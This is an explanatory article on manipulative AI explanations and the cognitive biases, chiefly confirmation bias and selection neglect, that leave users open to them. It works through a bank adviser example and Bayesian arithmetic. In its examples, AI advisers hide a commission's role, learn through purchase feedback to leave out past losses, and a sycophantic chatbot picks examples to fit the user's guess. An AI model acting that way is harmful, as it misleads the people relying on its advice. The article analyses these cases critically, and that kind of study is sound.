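# Cognitive biases that make users vulnerable to manipulative AI explanations

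## What is a manipulative AI explanation?

An AI explanation is the set of reasons that an AI system gives, or that a separate tool computes, for one of the system's outputs, such as a refused loan, a diagnosis or a recommended product. A manipulative explanation steers its reader without properly engaging their judgement. Most research on AI explanations belongs to explainable AI, or XAI. The field began with the expert systems of the 1980s, lost momentum, and revived in the 2010s, when the most successful machine-learning models had become too complicated for anyone to tell by inspecting them why they produced a given output. Researchers hoped that people would catch more errors if they could see the reasons for an output. In the early 2020s, some of them, along with philosophers and legal scholars, began to ask whether explanations could themselves do harm, and whether cognitive biases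 (regular errors in human judgement) make people easier to steer.

### One recommendation and three explanations

Suppose a bank's app includes an AI adviser. A client tells it she has 20,000 euros and wants to buy a flat in six years, and it suggests a fund that holds shares in technology companies. She asks why.

One possible answer is a list of influential factors, which tools such as LIME and SHAP can compute. SHAP takes the difference between the model's average score and the present score and splits it among the inputs, so that the parts add up exactly to that difference. If the average score is 50 and this fund scores 78 for this client, the list might show +14 for her six-year horizon, +9 for her income and +5 for the fund's recent returns. LIME instead varies the inputs a little, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that holds only for cases close to hers.

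The client might instead get a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the output, such as "had your income been 10,000 euros lower, the adviser would have suggested the bond fund". Anyone with access to the model can check this by rerunning it with the lower figure. But many counterfactuals are true of the same recommendation. A shorter investment horizon or a smaller sum might also have changed the recommendation, so some person or program has to choose which counterfactual she sees.

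A language model could instead write her the rationale that, with six years ahead of her, a growth fund gives her deposit the best chance of keeping pace with house prices. This answer is the easiest to read but the least closely connected to the recommendation.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi (2022) point out in *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation* that a plausible explanation need not be faithful. Suppose a ranking model chose the fund, and the bank's commission carries weight in the ranking. A language model then receives the fund's name and the client's profile and writes a paragraph connecting them. The paragraph cannot report the commission's role because the commission was not among the language model's inputs. Its content depends instead on what people usually write when they recommend a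 fund. Using one language model both to choose the fund and to explain the choice does not by itself make the explanation faithful, because the explanation is just more output, and a good reason for buying a fund reads the same whether or not it influenced the choice.

Even if the fund has kept pace with house prices, the rationale is unfaithful if that fact had no influence on the ranking. The explanation "our commission made up a third of the score" could be faithful even though the advice is bad. The other two formats don't guarantee faithfulness either, because LIME's simple model is an approximation and a list of the top three factors leaves out the commission if it ranks fourth.

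### What makes a judgement biased

The client reads the rationale and buys the fund. Whether bias influenced that decision depends on what "bias" means. *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust* (Pareek, Boonprakong et al., 2026) defines cognitive biases as systematic deviations from rational judgement. This is the common definition, and its clarity depends on how clearly "rational" is defined.

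One standard is probability theory. If the client thinks "technology shares will boom and my fund will gain" is more likely than "my fund will gain", she has made an error whatever the market does, because two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Another standard is her own considered preferences. Suppose she decided last month, calmly and with the figures in front of her, that she could not accept losing more than a tenth of the deposit. If she now buys a fund that has twice lost a third of its value, her choice conflicts with that decision, though it breaks no rule of probability.

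"Systematic" means that the errors tend to go in the same direction. A client who misreads a fee of 1.5 per cent as 0.5 per cent has made a slip, but clients who regularly underestimate the fees of funds they already like are showing a bias.

The choice of standard matters because the same habit can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a client may trust advisers more when they give reasons. If advisers who give reasons are generally better, this habit makes her more accurate over a lifetime of advice. It misleads her only when an adviser can produce fluent reasons for anything. Some would call the habit a bias and others a sensible rule of thumb in an unlucky setting, and they can't settle the disagreement without a stated standard.

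### Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi's argument

Carli and colleagues write about persuasive technologies, which people use to change their own behaviour, for instance to exercise more or save money. They doubt that explanations reliably provide the transparency, safety or autonomy for which designers of these systems tend to use them as a safeguard. An explanation that one user finds clear may mean nothing to another. If an explanation takes too much effort to follow, people pay less attention to it and draw hastier conclusions. Even a user who understands every step may not know what is influencing her.

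Their argument rests on a contrast between persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion, they say, starts from the user's stated goal, uses evidence and examples to show that the recommendation is the best way to reach it, and leaves her free to follow the advice, ignore it or do the opposite. They borrow the phrase "resistible incentive" for this. Whatever the client decides about the fund, she could later retrace how she reached that decision.

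They begin with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's description of manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. They then shift the emphasis from rationality to awareness. They observe that many unmanipulated choices are emotional or rest on poor evidence, and that a manipulated person can reason flawlessly towards the manipulator's end. However, she cannot reconstruct why she chose as she did and recognise the reason as her own. They also hold that manipulation can succeed even after it has been disclosed, so they consider informed consent a weak protection.

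The paper's working definition of manipulation covers three cases. In the first, the system and the user share a goal, but the explanation is incorrect or biased. For example, the adviser is trying to fund the client's flat, but its rationale overstates the fund's record. In the second, the explanation is correct, but the system's goal differs from the user's. Everything the adviser says about the fund is true, but it has ranked funds by how much they earn the bank. In the third, the explanation is incorrect or biased and the system's goal also differs from the user's.

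The second case is the most useful of the three because it shows that an accurate explanation can still be manipulative. However, the definition fits awkwardly with the contrast that leads up to it, because it omits awareness, on which the argument depended. A software fault that misstates the fund's fee would fall under the first case, though few people would call that manipulation. The list also seems to miss the case where the goal is agreed and every statement is true, but the statements are selected or arranged to suit what the client already hopes. This falls under the first case only if "biased" covers selection as well as error, and Carli and colleagues do not say whether it does.

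They give two psychological reasons to doubt that an explanation can make a user "really" aware of what is going on. First, people simplify. A client facing many different risks may lump them together as generally dangerous and base her decision on a picture that does not match the actual level of danger. Second, even people who understand a risk properly tend to underestimate the likely consequences of their own actions. An explanation can therefore leave the client with a false idea of what the adviser can do, of the interaction she is taking part in, or of the reasons for the recommendation. The cause may lie in the programming, the course of the conversation, or the user's own mind. Their examples of causes in the user's mind include a "tendency to assimilate only information that supports one's theory" and a tendency to value the goal one is pursuing above possible and future risks.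 The first is known as confirmation bias, while the second has no settled name but can be called goal over-valuation.

Carli and colleagues list these tendencies in a conceptual paper that reports no experiment. The parenthesis containing the list cites no study and ends in "etc.". The list gives a reason to look for an effect of bias on how people respond to AI explanations, but no evidence that the effect exists or of how large it might be.

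### Vulnerability, mistake and indifference

The same paper acknowledges that manipulation still lacks a clear definition. Philosophers have proposed several, but they disagree about whether to define it by the weakness of the person being influenced, the mistake that person makes, or the influencer's motive.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which manipulators typically achieve by exploiting a person's cognitive or emotional vulnerabilities to steer her towards their own ends. Klenk (2023) sets out this account in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* in order to reject it. In a version of the fund example that fits the account, the bank infers from the client's searches that she is anxious about house prices, and writes a rationale that focuses on them so that she will not think to ask about losses. This account will appeal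 to anyone who believes that biases make explanations dangerous, since a bias is an obvious candidate for the vulnerability.

Klenk argues that exploiting a vulnerability cannot be enough for manipulation, because people also do it openly. A manager who tells an employee to comply or suffer for it exploits her dependence, but by Susser and colleagues' own standard this is not manipulation, since nothing is hidden. Klenk also objects to making secrecy a requirement. If manipulation ends as soon as the victim notices it, the natural remedy is to train victims to notice, which shifts responsibility away from the manipulator. Finally, he asks what counts as a vulnerability, given that much of what leaves people open to influence is ordinary and useful.

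The dispute draws on a real case, the FICO credit score, which most American lenders use. The kinds of data that go into the score are public. The philosopher Hao Wang argued in 2022 that this openness is manipulative. According to Wang, people learn that the score rewards prompt payment, come to regard prompt payment as a natural norm, and stop asking whether the scoring system is fair, which suits the lenders. Klenk agrees that such openness can be manipulative but rejects Wang's reason. He replies that following norms is no more a vulnerability than being sociable is, and that if the scoring system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone explained it.

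According to Klenk, Robert Noggle views manipulation as influence intended to make another person violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion. In the fund example, the bank would be manipulating the client if it designed the rationale to make her more confident than the evidence allows, or more afraid of missing out than her situation warrants. She need not have any special weakness for this to work, but the bank must intend her to make the mistake.

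On Klenk's own proposal, the indifference view, someone manipulates another person when they aim to have an effect on that person but do not choose their method in order to reveal reasons to them. Suppose the bank has two drafts of the rationale, both true, and uses the second because more clients bought the fund after reading it. On the indifference view, the bank has manipulated its clients, even if the fund suits them and the second draft happens to be clearer. Klenk accepts this consequence, and a comparison with deception supports him, since a liar who is wrong about the facts may end up telling the truth and is still a liar. In his view, vulnerability does not make an influence manipulative, but it affects how much harm the indifference does.

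On this view, an AI explanation can be manipulative even if nobody has bad intentions. A company may add an explanation to its product because a regulator requires one, because it makes a good impression, or because the software library happened to include the function. Klenk counts all of these as motives that can leave an explanation manipulative. He does not require informing people to be the only motive, or even the main one, but he tentatively suggests that this motive must be robust. The company would have to make the same choice across a range of circumstances, including ones where a less informative text would have worked better.

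### An explanation that nobody meant to deceive

The accounts differ most clearly when no one is trying to mislead the client. Suppose first that the bank wants her to understand the fund and tests the rationale on readers to check that they understand it, but still produces a text that misstates the fee. On a literal reading of Carli and colleagues' first case, this is manipulation. Klenk says explicitly that a failed attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulation, and Noggle's view also rules it out, since nobody intended an error. The philosophers seem right here, because the client's complaint is about carelessness with facts.

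In a harder but more realistic version of the case, the bank trains its language model on feedback about whether clients invest. Rationales that mention past losses lead to fewer purchases, so the model gradually stops mentioning them over many rounds of training. No engineer decided on this or noticed it. The case is difficult for Noggle's account because the intention is missing. Susser and colleagues' account fits better, since the influence is hidden and may exploit a weakness, but it refers to the manipulator's ends, and it is not obvious who the manipulator is.

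Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short article by philosophers, offers a definition for this situation that does not require intention. It sets two conditions. The behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and that tendency must be part of the reason the behaviour exists. The second condition excludes accidental influence. A stranger who resembles someone's former partner may trigger that person's craving for alcohol, but the stranger does not look that way because of the effect. The bank's rationales are manipulative under this definition because they omit losses as a result of such omissions having made clients buy. They would not be manipulative if the model omitted losses merely because the brochures in its training data do. Klenk can reach the same verdict on the trained model by appealing to its function.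 He thinks a function is easier to ascribe to groups and machines than an intention, though he admits that it remains unclear whose motives count.

Something similar may happen in research itself. Carli and colleagues note that part of the XAI field now judges an explanation by the understanding, trust and satisfaction it inspires in users. Trust and satisfaction can rise without the user learning anything. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) go further, describing the field as an ideal breeding ground for deceptive explanations and demonstrating the problem in a user study. Conversation may add to the problem. In *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) examine "social" explanation systems, which adapt to the user in dialogue. A skilled user with a healthy distrust can press such a system until it gives her an explanation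 relevant to her, but the back-and-forth and the human manner also make the system look trustworthy, however good or bad the explanation is.

The choice between these accounts affects what an experiment can establish. Researchers can measure whether clients buy the fund, what they believe about it and whether they noticed the losses. These results give direct evidence about exploited weaknesses and induced mistakes, but not about why a company chose one text over another. On the indifference view, a laboratory study can show how much an indifferent explanation would sway people, but determining whether a given bank's explanation is manipulative requires examining the bank's records and training methods.

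### How biases and explanations affect each other

Exploiting a cognitive bias is only one way an explanation can interact with it. In *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) searched 285 papers, selected the 37 that reveal cognitive biases related to explainable AI, and found four ways the two interact.

Biases influence how developers design explanations. For example, people treat explaining as a social exchange and expect to be able to ask questions back, so interactive tools suit them better. Biases also distort studies that evaluate explanations, because participants' tastes and background knowledge affect their ratings, and because people often fail to notice that an image has changed. Explanations can in turn reduce biases or make them worse. Brand (2023), summarising the review, says the main benefit is that explanations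 temper excessive optimism about an algorithm before people start to use it. But reading an explanation carefully is hard and trusting it is easy, so users may rely on it too much, rely on it too little, or misapply it.

When an explanation aggravates a bias, the effect does not always favour the party that wrote it, because the bias can also make users rely too little on the AI. For example, the client might turn against the fund because the rationale mentions a company she dislikes.

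Bertrand and colleagues identified 53 biases in their review. Where a study did not name a bias, they supplied one themselves, using existing taxonomies, surveys and general knowledge. The count therefore includes their interpretations of other people's results and is not the number of biases isolated in experiments. In many cases they preferred the term "explanatory heuristics", because these habits are part of how people explain things and need not lead to error. The missing standard is a problem here too, and one of their proposals for future research is to work out which of the biases are harmful, helpful or neither.

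Later reviews examined more studies and added some detail about mechanisms. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a preregistered review of experiments with human participants, narrowed 26,290 records to 229 full texts. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) separates failures that originate in the system from those that originate in the user. This distinction is useful for the fund, where either an unfaithful rationale or a hopeful client can cause trouble without the other. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, covers several in which simply having an explanation raised people's trust, apparently because they took it as a sign of competence regardless of its content. It also cites a study in which both AI experts and novices trusted numbers more than was warranted, so technical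 training may protect people less than one would expect.

Evidence on individual biases has grown more slowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people neglect base rates when an AI system assists them, still describes empirical work on cognitive biases in human–AI interaction as sparse. Few researchers had examined how a specific bias affects AI-assisted decisions, and some had instead studied fast, intuitive "system one" thinking in general. Such a broad experiment can show that people read explanations carelessly, but not whether they went wrong because the explanation matched their beliefs, because they badly wanted the promised outcome, or because they were in a hurry.

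## What is confirmation bias, and when is it an error?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Researchers have used the term for several different habits, as Klayman and Ha observed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987).

Suppose the bank's client already believes that technology funds keep pace with house prices. To check, she might look up how several technology funds have done, but no other kind. This is a positive test strategy, testing a belief on cases where it predicts a "yes". If someone offers her two articles, one for technology shares and one against, she might open only the one in favour, which psychologists call selective exposure. Or she might read both and find fault only with the one she disagrees with, which is biased assimilation.

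Carli and colleagues' phrase about assimilating only information that supports one's theory fits biased assimilation best, because people can assimilate only what they have already seen. This habit also applies most directly to the adviser's rationale, because the client did not pick that text from a list. But all three habits affect what she already believes when she reads it.

### Wason's number puzzle

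In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule. He asked them to discover the rule by writing down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. The students were to announce the rule only when highly confident, and they could continue after a wrong announcement, for up to 45 minutes. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

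Most students began with something narrower, and "rises by two" was the commonest wrong answer at the first announcement. A student who holds that hypothesis can test it on many sets, but few of them help:

| Set | Prediction of "rises by two" | Wason's answer | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | fits | fits | none |
| 6-4-2 | does not fit | does not fit | none |
| 1-2-9 | does not fit | fits | refuted |

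The set 8-10-12 fits both the student's rule, that the numbers rise by two, and Wason's rule, that they rise. The answer "fits" therefore cannot favour either rule, however many such sets the student tries. Only a set that breaks the student's rule and fits Wason's can refute the student's hypothesis, such as 1-2-9, which rises by unequal steps. The student would also expect 6-4-2 to fail, but it breaks both rules, so the result cannot separate them.

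The triple 8-10-12 does rule out "the numbers add up to twelve", which one student proposed, and "multiples of the first number", which several did. But it doesn't help distinguish "rises by two" from "rises", which most students needed to do.

Six of the 29 students announced the right rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one first, and one never announced anything. The six had written eight sets on average, and the 22 had written fewer than four. Wason also compared how often each student's sets conflicted or agreed with the student's written reasons. The ratio of conflicts to agreements averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22.

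One first-year student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, then announced that the rule was to add two each time. When told this was wrong, she announced that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and then that the same number is added each time. These are nearly the same rule in different words. After 17 minutes she tried 1-4-9 and found the correct rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with language models, reports that 21 of Wason's 29 students eventually found it.

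Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs. He considered another explanation, that the students expected only one rule to fit 2-4-6, as in number-series questions on intelligence tests. That could explain the 13 who announced a wrong rule once, but hardly the nine who did so twice or more, because they had already learned that several rules fitted.

A variation on the puzzle suggests that the students lacked a second hypothesis. In a 1980 experiment described by Klayman and Ha, Ryan Tweney and colleagues kept Wason's rule but changed the answers. Participants heard that a set was a "DAX" or a "MED" instead of "fits" or "does not fit". Every rising set was a DAX, and every other set was a MED. Participants ran even fewer tests that they expected to fail, yet many more of them solved the puzzle. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for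 examples of both, which led them to the sets that mattered. Jhaveri and colleagues found that similar wording also raised language models' success rate in eight of eleven set-ups.

### When positive testing works

Klayman and Ha argue that Wason's conclusion conflates two ways of "seeking disconfirmation": testing a case in which the hypothesis predicts a "no", and testing a case that is likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Wason designed his puzzle so that the two coincide, but a small change to the rule makes them differ.

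If the rule had been "three even numbers", a student who believed it was "rises by two" could have tried 1-3-5, expected a "yes", and learned from the "no" that she was wrong. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only sets that rise by two could have refuted her. Sets that do not rise by two cannot be consecutive even numbers, so they would all have received the "no" she expected, and a student who tried to refute her rule by testing only such sets would have kept believing it.

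Outside the laboratory, people seldom know which of these situations they are in. Klayman and Ha therefore ask which kind of test is more likely, on average, to expose a mistake. The answer depends on how common the property is. Suppose 1,000 funds are on sale and 100 of them will keep pace with house prices. The client believes these are the 100 technology funds, but only 60 technology funds will keep pace, along with 40 funds of other kinds. If she checks a technology fund, she has a 40 per cent chance of finding one that contradicts her belief. If she checks one of the 900 other funds, the chance is 40 in 900, or about 4 per cent.

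If a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have the property, and that share of all cases is *p*, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a negative test. When *p* is 0.1, it is nine times as likely. Klayman and Ha think that most real questions concern properties that only a minority of cases have, such as a disease or a planetary system. They compare a negative test, such as looking for people with AIDS among those believed not to be at risk, to searching for a needle in a haystack.

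The strategy fails when most cases have the property, because the ratio then drops below one and negative tests do better. It also fails when the hypothesis is much too narrow, as in Wason's puzzle. Rising sets are fairly rare there (about one in six, if the numbers come from a large range), but sets that rise by exactly two are a tiny fraction of them. A client has the same problem if she believes that only this bank's fund keeps pace with house prices, when any cheap share fund would. Every check on the fund supports her belief without leading her to the cheaper funds.

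The best test also depends on which mistakes would do the most harm. An employer who worries mainly about hiring incompetent people should follow up on the candidates who seemed good, which is a positive test. A doctor dealing with a dangerous infection should look for missed cases among the patients who tested negative. A positive test protects against error only if the answer comes from a source that does not depend on the hypothesis. This condition fails when an agreeable chatbot picks the examples, as in the version of Wason's puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026).

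Positive testing alone is a poor sign of bias. People can use it without wanting any particular answer, and under common conditions it finds their mistakes faster than negative testing does. The error is becoming more confident after a run of "yes" answers that they would have gotten even if their hypothesis were wrong.

### Choosing what to read

Selective exposure more often involves a wish to be right. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the classic explanation in 1957: people who have committed to a decision feel discomfort when they meet reasons against it. He called this discomfort cognitive dissonance and expected people to reduce it by gathering support for the decision and neglecting other information.

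In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision and then choose articles from a list of titles or summaries, half of which support that opinion or decision. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) pooled the results of such experiments and of field studies in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*. They found a preference for supporting information of 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36), which they call moderate. Dolores Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

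The preference for supporting information varied widely around the average, which Hart and colleagues trace to two motives, defending a view and getting the answer right. The preference was stronger when people held their view with conviction, when the view involved their values, and when they were closed-minded. But it was weaker among people who were confident in their view, perhaps because they had less to fear from a challenge. People preferred opposing information when it was useful for a current goal. In a 1964 experiment by Lance Canon, confident participants who expected to debate an issue chose more opposing material (d = −0.55), while unconfident participants who expected to write in support of their view strongly favoured supporting material (d = 1.14).

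Home buyers have a strong reason to want the truth. In Albarracín's example, people who really like a house still have it inspected before they buy it. After the purchase, they may care more about defending their choice. Hart and colleagues include a 1957 study of car owners in which the preference for congenial information was 0.95 among people with new cars and 0.63 among people with old ones. Both figures are well above the average, but two groups in a single study can't establish that buying causes the difference.

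The client can read mostly material that supports her view without making a mistake about probability. She might have time for only one article and good reason to trust its author. Her mistake would be to treat the articles she picked as a fair sample of what there was to read, which is known as selection neglect. A one-sided reading list also doesn't prove that she wanted one. In 1965, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed the early research and found that, in daily life, people mostly encounter information they agree with because their surroundings supply it. They found no consistent preference for such information in the laboratory experiments of the time, where people were free to choose.

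### Judging the same evidence differently

In the standard experiment on biased assimilation, participants don't choose what they read. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates, some who supported capital punishment and some who opposed it. Everyone received two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one with results supporting deterrence and one with results against it. The researchers kept the descriptions of the methods the same and varied only which results they paired with each method.

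Both camps judged the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, and reported that their beliefs had shifted accordingly as they read. Lord and colleagues concluded that the same mixed evidence can push opposing groups further apart, which they called attitude polarisation.

Later work supports the uneven judgement much better than the polarisation. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues. Polarisation appeared in participants' own reports of how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed, and was generally stronger among those with extreme views. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguishes polarisation, where a moderate opinion becomes extreme, from the formation of a moderate opinion by someone who started neutral. Researchers had previously counted the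 two together. On this stricter definition, polarisation after mixed evidence occurred but was infrequent.

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments in which 18,815 American participants judged closely matched information that either suited their politics or did not. The average correlation between political fit and participants' judgements was r = 0.245, and it was almost the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255). Squaring the average correlation shows that political fit accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in judgements.

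The 1979 result is far larger, at r = 0.643, or about 41 per cent of the variation. The five other capital punishment samples in Ditto and colleagues' table have correlations from 0.08 to 0.29. The 1979 experiment seems to have found a real tendency but, with only 48 participants, overestimated its size. Even the average of 0.245 may be somewhat high, since the published studies averaged 0.266 and the unpublished ones 0.139.

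The range of effects is more useful than the average for predicting how a client will read a rationale. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between situations from almost zero to nearly 0.49, and none of the features they examined explained the variation. Their experiments also concern politics, where people have allegiances to defend. A client may feel less strongly about a kind of fund, or more strongly if they have risked their home on it.

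These figures do not support the word "only" in Carli and colleagues' phrase. People give unwelcome evidence less credit than welcome evidence, but they do not ignore it.

### When doubting a contrary report is reasonable

Anyone who has good grounds for a belief also has grounds to doubt a report that contradicts it. A thermometer that reads 60°C in a London garden is probably broken, and it would be odd to call that judgement biased. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a degree of belief, called a prior, and revises it according to how likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false. Ditto and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian explanations of apparent bias are notoriously hard to rule out.

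Suppose the client has good evidence that her fund has usually kept pace with house prices, and is 90 per cent sure of it. She then reads in a report that it has not. Assume that half of all such reports are sound and always right, that the others are right only half the time, and that she cannot tell from the text which kind she has.

If she is right about the fund, only worthless reports can contradict her, and half of them will, so the chance of a contrary report is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she is wrong, every sound report and half of the worthless ones will contradict her, so the chance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Multiplying by her prior gives 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for being right and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for being wrong. A contrary report should therefore lower her confidence from 90 per cent to 0.225/(0.225 + 0.075), or 75 per cent.

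She can use the same figures to work out how far to trust the report. The chance that it is sound is 0.05/0.300, or about 17 per cent. Had it agreed with her, the chance would have been 0.45/0.700, or about 64 per cent. An unbiased client would therefore trust a report that agreed with her much more than one that disagreed, even if the two had looked equally good before she reached their conclusions. Lord and colleagues found the same pattern in their students' ratings, so the difference alone does not show that the students reasoned badly.

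The error comes if she uses her prior again. Having decided that the report has only a one-in-six chance of being sound, she might go back to her original 90 per cent and ask how far such a feeble report should move her. The answer is to about 87 per cent. But the report looked feeble largely because she was 90 per cent sure it was wrong, and she has now let that confidence count both against the report and against its conclusion. The effect grows if she treats every new report in this way:

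| Independent reports read | Confidence if the prior counts once | Confidence if it counts twice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| One against | 75% | 87% |
| Three against | 25% | 70% |
| One for and one against | 90% | 97% |

After three contrary reports she should think she is probably wrong, but she is still fairly sure she is right. The last row resembles the mixed evidence of 1979. Two equally good reports that disagree should cancel out and leave her confidence unchanged. If she counts her prior twice, the reports make her more confident, and a sceptic who started at 10 per cent and made the same mistake would fall to about 3 per cent. In this example, the two can reasonably rate the reports differently, but they have no good reason to move further apart in their beliefs.

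However, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. This could happen when people have different background knowledge. For example, two clients learn that a fund rose by 40 per cent last year. One has good reason to think that such rises continue, and the other has good reason to think that they reverse. The news should make the first client more optimistic about the fund and the second less optimistic, without either of them counting any evidence twice.

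To limit how much of their result Bayesian reasoning could explain, Ditto and colleagues left out studies that measured only a change in general attitude. They kept experiments in which participants judged the matched information itself, for example by rating a study's methods. This helps, but it can't rule out the Bayesian explanation because, as the calculation shows, a reader who suspects flaws she can't see can legitimately treat a study's result as a clue to the quality of its method. In some of the experiments, only the party backing a policy varied, and a party's support can also be a clue to what a policy will do.

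The excuse weakens as evidence becomes easier to check. If the client can compare the fund's audited returns with an official house-price index, a strong prior gives her little reason to doubt the comparison. The excuse also depends on where her 90 per cent prior came from. Past returns and independent advice can justify a prior. If hers came from wanting the flat, or from an earlier message by the same adviser, she could follow Bayes' rule and still have no good reason to dismiss the report.

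## How do AI explanations reinforce what a user already believes?

An AI explanation can strengthen a belief the user already holds, for instance by citing only examples that fit it or by presenting the AI's reasons as if they were her own. Whether she then follows the AI's advice is a separate matter. The bank's client might find the rationale for the technology fund convincing because it repeats what she already thinks about house prices, and still leave her deposit in a savings account. Or she might buy the fund even though she thinks the rationale is poor. Her confidence in her existing beliefs can also change independently, since a chatbot may raise it without recommending anything.

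### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Suppose the client tells a chatbot that technology funds usually keep pace with house prices, and it answers with a year in which they did. The example is accurate, but its value as evidence depends on how the chatbot chose the year. If it chose at random, the example gives her belief some support. If it looked for a year that fit her belief, it would probably have found one even if the funds had fallen behind in most years.

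Batista and Griffiths model this problem mathematically. The user in their model follows Bayes' rule perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. Her one mistake is to assume that the chatbot draws its examples from the world, when it draws them from the hypothesis she has just stated. They show that such users get no closer to the truth on average, although each is likely to become more confident in her hypothesis.

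The result is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine 100 clients who all give a 60 per cent chance to "technology funds usually keep pace" and 40 per cent to "they usually fall behind". If the optimistic view is right, the funds keep pace in 80 per cent of years, and if the pessimistic view is right, in 30 per cent. Each client tells the chatbot one guess. The clients guess in proportion to their beliefs, so 60 say "keep pace" and 40 say "fall behind". The chatbot then shows each client the kind of year she should expect if her guess is right:

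| Client's guess | Sees a good year | Sees a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep pace" (60 clients) | 48 | 12 |
| "Fall behind" (40 clients) | 12 | 28 |
| All 100 clients | 60 | 40 |

A client who sees a good year applies Bayes' rule, weighing 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the optimistic view against 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for the pessimistic one. Her belief in the optimistic view rises to 0.48/0.60, or 80 per cent. After a bad year, the same calculation gives 0.12/0.40, or 30 per cent. With 60 clients at 80 per cent and 40 at 30 per cent, the average is 60 per cent, the same as at the start, and none of these calculations uses the funds' real record.

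If the funds do usually fall behind, and the chatbot had instead picked years at random from the record, 30 clients would have seen a good year and 70 a bad one. Their average belief in the optimistic view would have dropped from 60 to 45 per cent, which is closer to the truth.

The general proof rests on two sums that cancel. Write *p*(*h*) for the user's belief in a hypothesis *h* before she sees the example, *h*\* for the hypothesis she states, and *d* for the example. Users see *d* with a probability of

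Σ *p*(*d* | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\*), added up over every hypothesis *h*\* that a user might state.

Bayes' rule gives the user's new belief in *h* as

*p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / Σ *p*(*d* | *h*′) *p*(*h*′), where the sum runs over every hypothesis *h*′ she considers possible.

The two sums are the same quantity written with different letters. The average new belief is the new belief after each example times the probability of that example, added up over all possible examples. Multiplying by that probability cancels the denominator, so each term becomes *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*). The probabilities of all possible examples under *h* add up to one, so the total is *p*(*h*), the belief the user started with. The same argument applies to every later exchange.

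The average belief in the optimistic view stays at about 60 per cent, but individual clients' beliefs change a great deal. Suppose each client repeats her original guess and receives ten examples in the typical proportions. A client who guessed "keep pace" sees eight good years and two bad ones, and ends up 99.7 per cent sure that she was right. A client who guessed "fall behind" sees three good years and seven bad ones, and ends up 99.6 per cent sure of the opposite. The clients all began with the same beliefs and reasoned in the same way, but they now disagree almost completely because they happened to voice different guesses.

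They would have converged if the examples had come from the real record. Batista and Griffiths show that a user who sees enough such examples comes to favour whichever of her hypotheses best predicts real events (the one with the lowest cross-entropy with the truth). If one of her hypotheses is exactly right, her belief in it approaches certainty.

The exact cancellation depends on the assumption that people state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If all 100 clients had instead stated the view they thought more likely, they would all have received examples fitting "keep pace", and the average belief in it would have risen to 70 per cent. Without the assumption, then, the average can move towards the popular guess, whether or not that guess is true.

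A client who knew how the chatbot chose its years would ignore them, because her chance of seeing a good year depended on what she had said, not on the funds. Failing to account for this is called selection neglect, and a client can do it even if she has no preference for the answer. A team led by Kartik Chandra at MIT published a related formal proof in February 2026. According to United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket*, the proof implies that a chatbot's agreement can lead even a perfectly rational person into delusion.

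An AI explanation can reinforce a belief the user never stated, because the wording of a question can reveal it. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky, who found that people often choose online search terms that fit what they already suspect, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than the neutral "caffeine health effects". The search engine then returns pages that match those terms. The searchers did not notice that their wording was one-sided, and did not correct for it.

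### Testing the prediction with 2-4-6

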